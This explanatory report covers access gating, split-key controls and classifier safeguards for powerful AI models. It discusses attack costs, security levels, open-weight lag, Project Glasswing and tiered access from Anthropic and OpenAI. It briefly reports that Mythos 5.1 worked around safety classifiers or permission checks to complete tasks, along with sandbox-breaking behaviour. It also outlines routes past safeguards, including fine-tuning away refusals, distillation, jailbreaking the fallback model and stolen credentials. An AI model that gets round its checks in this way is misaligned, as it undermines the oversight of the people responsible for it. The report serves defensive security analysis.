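# Access gating and split-key controls for powerful AI models

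## What can be separated from a powerful model

Anthropic, an American AI developer, sells the same underlying model under two names at the same price, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 will do work in those fields that Fable's safeguards block, but it is available only to organizations that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting.

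Access gating and split-key controls are meant to let many people use a model while only a few can use its most dangerous abilities. A restricted ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, is called the locked capability. The public part is everything that a person without authorization can use or hold, whether that is a hosted service, an encrypted file or downloadable model weights. Training the ability out of the model for everyone would make a barrier unnecessary, but vaccine researchers and security engineers would lose the ability too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, researchers have also struggled to make such removal robust.

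### Holding a model and sending it requests

A powerful AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the first stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The weights are the result of this training, and anyone who has them in readable form has the model.

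Inference is using the finished model to answer requests, which leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Most people have no direct access to the weights or the chips. They use a chat page, or their software sends requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program requests a service from another. To gain access, they present a credential, such as an account, an API key or a hardware security key.

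A safeguard is anything the developer adds to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as the safety classifiers that the Fable models rely on. Anthropic describes these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding.

Someone who may only send requests depends on the developer's computers for every answer. The developer can log the requests, run a classifier over them, limit their rate, close the account, or later withdraw the capability. A person who has the weights can avoid all these controls by running the model on their own machine without the classifier. The weights still contain the trained refusals, but fine-tuning removes them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the older experiments: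 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues achieved a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Those models are old and the price for a current one would differ, but the weakness remains. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as a main reason to protect weights, since an attacker can remove the safeguards and keep the full capabilities.

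Publishing weights also cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that others have stored.

The distinction between querying a model and holding its weights is not always clear. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. Zhan and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also covers, used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. An attacker can also use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation copies only what the attacker can get the model to output, so a barrier that blocks the locked capability should also keep an imitator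 from copying it. If the barrier leaks, the attacker can train on the outputs that get through.

### Five places for a barrier

The most familiar setting is a hosted service, where an unauthorized person can send requests through an ordinary account, but the developer keeps the weights and withholds any answer that would show the locked capability. This is access gating, which means giving users different capabilities of a model according to their credentials. Fable and Mythos are an example. The developer can adjust the gate after launch, but it works only while the weights stay under the developer's control.

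The stored weights therefore need a barrier around them. The developer keeps every readable copy, and an outsider has nothing or, at worst, a stolen encrypted file. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for very high security, would confine the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Requests and answers may cross the boundary, but the standard limits how fast data can leave, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. This limit is useful because answers are much smaller than weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to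 withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Weights have to be readable somewhere to run, so if the machine belongs to someone else, its owner may be able to read them. A hardware barrier addresses this by keeping the readable weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. The owner holds only an encrypted copy of the model. Before releasing a decryption key, the developer can demand attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about what it is and which software it is running. The protection this gives at present is doubtful, because even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and according to *AI Security Priorities* an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. The agenda therefore proposes a dedicated secure weight module with far less to attack.

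The developer can also split the model itself. In a partitioned model, the public holds some parts, which may form a complete general-purpose model, and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers or gives them only to approved users. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, review several such designs, including small add-on sets of weights, one per subject, that a system loads only for users with the right permission. They object that someone has to distribute the extra weights securely, which becomes impractical as models grow and access levels multiply. A more basic problem is that an attacker may be able to do without the missing part or train a replacement.

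El Feghali and colleagues propose putting the barrier inside the model's weights, so that anyone can download all of them and the developer keeps back only a compact secret. This is a capability lock, which means training a model to show an ability only when someone supplies a secret. Earlier locks used a password in the request, but Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations restores the ability without the password. El Feghali and colleagues instead use a secret list of swaps that moves about 5% of the model's weights to new positions, and the rearranged model has skills that the public arrangement lacks. So far they have built this in models with 180 million and 650 million weights, which are tiny by current standards, using harmless stand-ins for a dangerous ability, such as a command of Spanish.

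### Locks, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization decides what that person may do. They can fail separately. A thief with a vetted biologist's password defeats authentication. If the biologist should not have been approved, authentication still works and the mistake is in the authorization. Both need a gatekeeper, a computer that checks each request before acting on it.

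Encryption can protect a model's weights without a gatekeeper. It scrambles the file so that only someone with the right key, a comparatively short string of digits, can restore it, and a stolen copy stays scrambled. But the protection lasts only while nobody is using the file. Ordinary hardware needs decrypted weights to run the model, and a user who receives both the file and the key has permanent access to the weights.

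The standard assumption about what attackers know dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". In its modern form, *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and that the designer should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

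An encrypted weight file can meet Kerckhoffs's standard. El Feghali and colleagues intend their capability lock to meet it too, since they publish the method and keep only the list of swaps secret. But an attacker can defeat a safety classifier without a key, by finding a phrasing it fails to catch and getting the locked capability through an ordinary account. Secrecy about how the classifier works may slow that search, but by Kerckhoffs's standard the developer should not rely on it, and has to test how long the classifier holds against people who know it well.

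Petitcolas also concludes from the 1883 list that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. Weights make a poor secret by this measure. They are enormous, many machines need them at once, and a developer cannot replace stolen weights the way a bank replaces a stolen card, because training another model would be very expensive and the stolen one would still work.

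### Where the ideas came from

The two-person rule for American Minuteman missiles addresses a related problem with metal keys. The codes that verify a launch order are kept in a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers on duty can open only one. Both officers must then turn launch keys in slots too far apart for one person to reach, and a second crew in another control center must do the same. The rule restrains only the crews, since an American president can order a launch alone.

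In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently developed secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that at least a chosen number of holders must work together to rebuild it. This deliberately gives up the convenience of Kerckhoffs's fifth requirement, that using the system must not take more than one person.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave the AI version its name. Developers at the time mostly asked which research outputs to publish and which to conceal. Shevlane treated a model as both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires controls on who may use the model and for what. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, because users could otherwise alter or rebuild the model to get around the use controls.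 His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

Shevlane also argued that publishing only some of the pieces cannot do the same job. He wrote that there is no sweet spot where users know just enough for the beneficial applications, because they either know too little to run the technology or know enough to use it however they like. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive outputs and published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. The argument is convincing for withheld code, which a competent programmer can rewrite, but less clearly right for withheld weights, which take data and computing power to replace. Partitioned models in effect depend on weights being harder to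 replace than code.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies that also profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Shevlane seems right about open release. But having outside bodies set the terms depends on their being willing and able to do the work, and no developer can build that into a model.

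The test of a separation is what it makes an attacker do that they would not otherwise have to do. Names, contracts and the amount of cryptography involved are of very little help in judging this by themselves. DialoGPT is a clear example, because withholding the code only meant that an attacker who downloaded the model also had to search the web. Someone who wants Fable's locked capability has to get past the classifiers or obtain a vetted organization's credential, and neither requires stealing the weights.

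## Stating what the separation has to stop

A developer can test whether a barrier is secure only after deciding what it has to stop. A usable security claim has five parts: the locked capability, the public part, the attacker, the attacker's budget, and how long the barrier must hold. For example, a hypothetical developer might claim that until the end of June, a criminal group with $100,000 and no vetted account cannot get its hosted model to turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break into a system). A tester with the same budget can then try to prove the claim false.

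Changing any part can change which mechanism is suitable. If the public part is a set of downloadable weights, a safety classifier on the developer's servers is useless. If the attacker is an employee who runs those servers, vetting customers does not help.

The locked capability should be a specific task, not a whole field. "Cybersecurity" includes both spotting a flaw in a page of code and building a working attack, and cheap models are much closer to matching the best ones at spotting flaws than at building attacks. The claim should also include a deadline. Without one, the developer is promising that the barrier will hold forever, which no developer can guarantee while rival models improve.

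### The three-cost formula

An attacker can bypass the barrier, obtain the key or credential that opens it, or get the same capability elsewhere. The barrier is worth the smallest of the three costs:

W = min(B, K, E)

B is the cost of bypassing the controls, K is the cost of obtaining a key or credential, and E is the cost of getting the capability elsewhere. Stealing readable weights counts as a bypass. Each cost includes labor and equipment as well as cash.

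Suppose, with invented figures, that getting past a model's classifiers costs $200,000, stealing a vetted user's credential costs $50,000, and running an adequate rival model costs $2,000. The barrier is worth only $2,000, because that is the cheapest route. It will stop someone with $200 to spend but not a gang with $20,000. Making the classifiers ten times as expensive to bypass would not raise that value. If the rival model did not exist, the barrier would be worth $50,000, and the developer should spend on protecting credentials before improving the classifiers.

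The rival model only has to be good enough for the attacker's task. In June 2026, for instance, weaker models matched the results of a reported bypass of Fable.

The three costs also have to be for the same amount of use. Suppose the $2,000 pays for one exploit and the gang wants a hundred. The rival model now costs $200,000, but one stolen credential might be enough for all hundred if the developer doesn't notice, so the barrier is worth $50,000 again. Sharing a bypass makes the barrier worth less, because whoever finds it pays the full $200,000 but anyone they share it with pays almost nothing.

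These numbers will be rough. E is usually the easiest to measure, because the developer can run the rival models itself. Measuring in money also understates the appeal of a downloaded model, which leaves no logs with a developer and can't be switched off.

### Attackers and RAND's security levels

The costs vary between attackers, so the developer has to apply the formula to each one separately. The usual scale of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a developer's defenses could probably withstand. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company.

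*Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against professional criminals looking for easy opportunities, SL3 against crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 against the routine operations of capable states, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

RAND's levels measure only how well a developer protects its weights from theft. Better protection against theft doesn't stop someone with an ordinary account from fooling a classifier, and it doesn't change what rival models can do. The levels in the table below are RAND's, and the other columns follow from the three costs.

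| Attacker | RAND level | Likely cheapest route | Barrier to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | SL1 | Rewording requests on an ordinary account, or using an open-weight model | Access gating with safety classifiers |
| Opportunistic criminal | SL2 | An open-weight model or a stolen password | Access gating with credentials that are hard to steal |
| Organized criminal group | SL3 | An open-weight model, or a vetted user's credential | The same, with encrypted weights and close monitoring of vetted accounts |
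| Insider | SL3 | Access that comes with the job | A split key, so that no employee can decrypt the weights alone |
| State, routine operation | SL4 | Its own model, or theft of the weights | A split key that works only on approved hardware |
| State, top priority | SL5 | Theft of the weights, if necessary by compromising the hardware | Isolated facilities with slow outside links, in addition to all of the above |

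For insiders, K can be close to zero, which makes the other two costs irrelevant. A state may be able to build a comparable model itself, but stealing the weights would save it the cost of training.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack methods and its own five cumulative levels. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Such a leak helps a rival build the capability, which lowers E even if the developer's weights and keys stay safe.

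### How long a gate lasts

E falls over time because other developers catch up, and some of them publish their weights. Running an open-weight model also gets cheaper as hardware improves.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag by finding the older closed model that each new open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven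 months older. A long run in the network cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the older model.

Estimates from other groups are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a model released four months before it, but its overall capabilities about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months across all abilities since January. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cybersecurity in October was six to seven months.

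Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure may be a better guide to what an attacker would get.

The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into exploits that gave full control over what code ran, and Kimi K3 did this for none. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed a similar split in August. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, but trailed Fable 5 at developing exploits, as Axios' *A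 Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A developer therefore needs to know the lag for the locked capability, because an average across cybersecurity could be off by months.

AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, had made in April. By December, one had exceeded that jump. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on new simulated networks, a lag of five months. Kimi completed the full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Each success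 cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders, so real companies could be much harder to attack.

Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models did. The lag therefore limits how long a gate on any one model is useful, but the developer can gate the next model when it arrives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI cites, expects that sometime in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

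Rival developers can lengthen the lag by holding back their weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, but only for two weeks while security partners examined the model. Epoch AI later used it to build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. The invented $2,000 in the example above is therefore not far from a real price, at least for this task.

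All the specialized estimates here are for cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. A developer that wants to lock a biological capability would have to measure the lag separately.

### Repeating Mythos's findings with cheaper models

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Within days, Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system for finding flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. Fort cut out the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, added some context, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw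 in OpenBSD, a related system, only one model gave the complete explanation.

One objection is that Fort had already done the searching for the cheap models. Mythos started with a whole codebase, and finding the right function among many thousands is a large part of the work. Fort accepts that the tests do not show a cheap model finding and exploiting a flaw unaided, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search before passing code to a cheap model.

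A second objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. Every model flagged the broken code every time, but only one consistently recognized the repaired code as safe. This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, because a model that flagged all code as broken would pass the same test.

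Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* made the test harder by giving five models the whole file, eight times each. None produced a completely correct finding on the OpenBSD flaw. The open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function in all eight attempts but making it the main finding only once. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) used two closed models that anyone could pay to use, and concluded that the building blocks were available outside Anthropic's program but were still difficult to use reliably.

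The gap was wider for exploits. Mythos's FreeBSD attack got around a size limit in an inventive way that none of Fort's models found. Several suggested alternatives that Fort considered plausible but did not run.

In April, E was already very low for recognizing a flaw in code that someone had singled out, but considerably higher for searching a large program or building a difficult exploit. Fort's results are a good reason not to spend money locking the first ability, but they provide little evidence about whether to lock the other two.

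### What defenders did with the time

A barrier that lasts five months may still be worth building if defenders can use those months to repair their software. Anthropic began Project Glasswing for this purpose on April 7, 2026, giving companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the program gave them "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

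In the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a publicly available Claude model. This is some of the best evidence that gated access helped defenders more than a public model did, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. By October, Anthropic had counted 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

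Fixing flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a Claude model that was not restricted.

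The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on software flaws. On November 2, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, 217 of them marked as fixed. It had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months. VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly cataloged flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Attackers had exploited two of them, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired flaws before attackers could use them.

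The severity ratings may be inflated too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November count, compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its ledger showed 202, so the number of fixes is uncertain.

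KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own products, the ledger does not show it. The objection is fair, but it also means the public has to take Anthropic's word for most of the benefit. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic withholds details because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. That is true, but publishing only the total number of flaws its partners have fixed would carry much less risk.

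There is good evidence that early access helped well-staffed companies, but only weak evidence that it helped volunteer projects. Nobody has shown how many attacks early access prevented. The pressure on defenders had not eased by October, when *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a rush of critical disclosures and reports of strained emergency teams. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working.

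A developer can use the repair times to set the deadline in its security claim. By convention, the software industry publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. If open-weight models lag by five months, a flaw that defenders find in the first month should be public and mostly repaired before an open-weight model catches up. A flaw found in the fourth month may not be. The Firefox exploits also suggest that attackers can work from a fix before users have installed it.

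## Serving one model at two levels of access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Their differences come from the software around the weights. If a vetted security engineer and a stranger send the same request for a browser exploit, Anthropic's servers must ensure that only the engineer gets it.

### The path of a request

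The request arrives with a credential. Anthropic's servers check it, or a cloud company's servers do if the customer buys access through one. This check establishes only which account the request came from. If a thief has the engineer's API key, every later step will treat the thief as the engineer.

The servers then check the developer's records to see what the account may use. They have to rely on these records because anyone can claim to be an authorized tester, and the model can't reliably tell whether such claims are true. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. An error in the records can inconvenience the engineer by leaving Fable's safeguards in place, or it can give a stranger access to Mythos, possibly without anyone noticing.

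If the account has only ordinary access, its requests next go through the safety classifiers. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses two stages. A probe screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work by reading the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Running the second stage on only part of the traffic saves money, but a request the probe misses never reaches that stage. Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's output, so an innocent-looking question can still trigger them if the answer is dangerous.

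If the classifiers fire, most of Anthropic's interfaces send the request to a weaker Opus model and notify the user. Fable can also run in a mode that blocks the response instead. If the classifiers do not fire, Fable answers, and only its training to refuse, a much weaker barrier, can prevent a harmful reply. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas, 94.7% of its replies were harmless, or 99.5% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were mild, but a failure rate of one in 19 would still be far too high for a locked capability.

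Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to find attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring doesn't undo answers the model has already given, but it may let the developer close the account before the attacker has everything they need.

The developer also has to run these checks where the model can't interfere with them. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

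### Lifting safeguards by domain

In April 2026, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release of Mythos Preview. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a public version of a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and the requests they blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic described Fable 5's performance in the rest as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

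Mythos 5 was Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and which ones depended on the user. Anthropic's security partners got a version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a trusted access program for biologists, which would vet them and give them a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Separating the permissions limits the damage from a stolen credential, since a biologist's account would not help someone who wants exploits.

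Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing fixes.

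High-risk dual use is the main reason to have two levels of access. A legitimate penetration test and a crime can involve identical requests, differing only in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either, however well Anthropic trains it. Anthropic therefore blocks this category for the public and vets users to decide who gets access.

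Anthropic has since changed what it lets the public do. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone search source code for flaws but still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This distinction is weak for open-source software, because attackers have the source code too.

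A better argument for the change is that the gate protected very little. Anthropic ran its models without safeguards on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos 5.1 found a memory-safety crash or something worse in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 did better only at the most serious level, taking control of what the program does next, which it achieved on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four.

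Version 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that its cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification program, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They can use the stronger model for this one defensive task but can't send it arbitrary requests.

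### The weaker model behind the classifiers

A fallback gives a legitimate user something better than a refusal. But a blocked attacker also gets an answer from a capable model, so the fallback must not have the locked capability itself. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well on them as Opus 4.8. It concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker nothing that Opus 4.8 does not, which is true as long as the classifiers work.

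The fallback model can also be easier to manipulate. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple offensive task, and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, for version 5.1, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack evaluations ran on the fallback model. A developer should therefore test the whole service, including the fallback, because an attacker can use an answer from either model.

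Notifying the user also helps attackers, who learn immediately that an attempt has failed and can adjust the next one. But if the service switches models silently, honest users get worse answers without knowing why. Notifying the user seems the better default, because a determined attacker can often detect the drop in quality anyway, while a researcher who isn't told of the switch may publish a subtly worse answer.

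### The safety margin

Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and allows only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

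The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is. It also makes many jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) less useful, because one that gets a request just past the classifiers may only unlock something in the harmless band. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June into this minor category.

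The margin burdens legitimate users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million sessions come from attackers and that the classifiers block 5% of all sessions. Even if they catch every attacker, 49,900 of the 50,000 blocked sessions are legitimate.

The blocks also affect some users more than others, which an average across all users doesn't show. Most people never ask about virology, but Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. That included ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic thought the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked,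 so Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

Blocks can also affect work unrelated to the locked domain. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside tester traced the problem to a classifier that handed the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. By paddo's account, Anthropic's figures also showed that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks that involved no cybersecurity.

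The programmer Willison (2026) quoted defenders' more specific argument that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for security, and that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairs. This is a strong argument against blocking the search for flaws, which Fable 5.1's rules largely allow in source code. It is a weaker argument against blocking finished exploits, which defenders need much less often.

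In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz defends the margin by pointing out that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. Someone who dislikes being sent to Opus in 5% of sessions could otherwise have had Opus in all of them. This is convincing for a programmer who rarely triggers the classifiers, but a virologist who always triggers them pays the price of a larger model without benefiting from it.

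The margin has shrunk since launch, the classifiers have become more accurate, or both. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Pogorelec, which is possible if the new classifiers are better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. But the block rate would also fall if the classifiers were simply less strict. Testing whether the safeguards are as robust would require comparing the rate of successful attacks on both versions in the same test.

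### OpenAI's per-request setting and cyber models

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity, has two tiers, Blue and the more permissive Red. Approved users can get fewer refusals from some of OpenAI's general-purpose models, and organizations in the Red tier can also use models that specialize in cybersecurity.

Approval alone does not change how a general-purpose model behaves. Before software can use Daybreak through the API, an owner of the approved organization must turn it on for a specific project other than the organization's default project. The software must then use a key from that project and include a setting in each request that names the Daybreak tier. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the general-purpose models, omits the setting, Terra answers with its standard safeguards. Terra also applies these safeguards to every request made through an older type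 of API connection, whatever the project's permissions.

Security engineers call this a fail-safe default. A bank might have a security team with Red approval and a customer chatbot on the same OpenAI account. If the chatbot's programmers forget the setting, their customers get the ordinary safeguards. If approved accounts had fewer safeguards by default, the same mistake would expose the locked capability to those customers. Anthropic's two model names work similarly, since a programmer who asks for Fable gets Fable's safeguards.

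The setting protects against accidents but does little against theft, because someone who steals a key from an enabled project can add the setting to their own requests. For GPT-6 Cyber, the newer of two current cyber models, OpenAI therefore also requires an organization to get separate approval and to send its requests from network addresses on an approved list. A thief would then need both the key and a way to send requests from inside the customer's network.

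Approved users of the cyber models still face some restrictions. OpenAI warns that its systems can block, slow or reroute a request that looks high-risk or ambiguous, and that the model may also refuse it.

### A switch on one model or a separate model

Fable and Mythos are the same model served at two levels of access. OpenAI's general-purpose models work the same way, with Daybreak turned on or off. This saves money because the developer trains and protects only one set of weights. Vetted users also get the full quality of the newest model, and the developer can change one person's permissions without affecting anyone else's.

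The weakness is that every member of the public uses a model with the locked capability. In Anthropic's Firefox test, models tried to turn known crashes into exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without some of a real browser's defenses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52%). If the classifiers miss an exploit request to Fable 5.1, the attacker gets the model with the 98% success rate, whereas the same miss on a service running only Opus 5 would expose the one with 52%. But a service running only Opus 5 would also deny the public Fable's other advantages over Opus, and Anthropic built the gate to avoid that.

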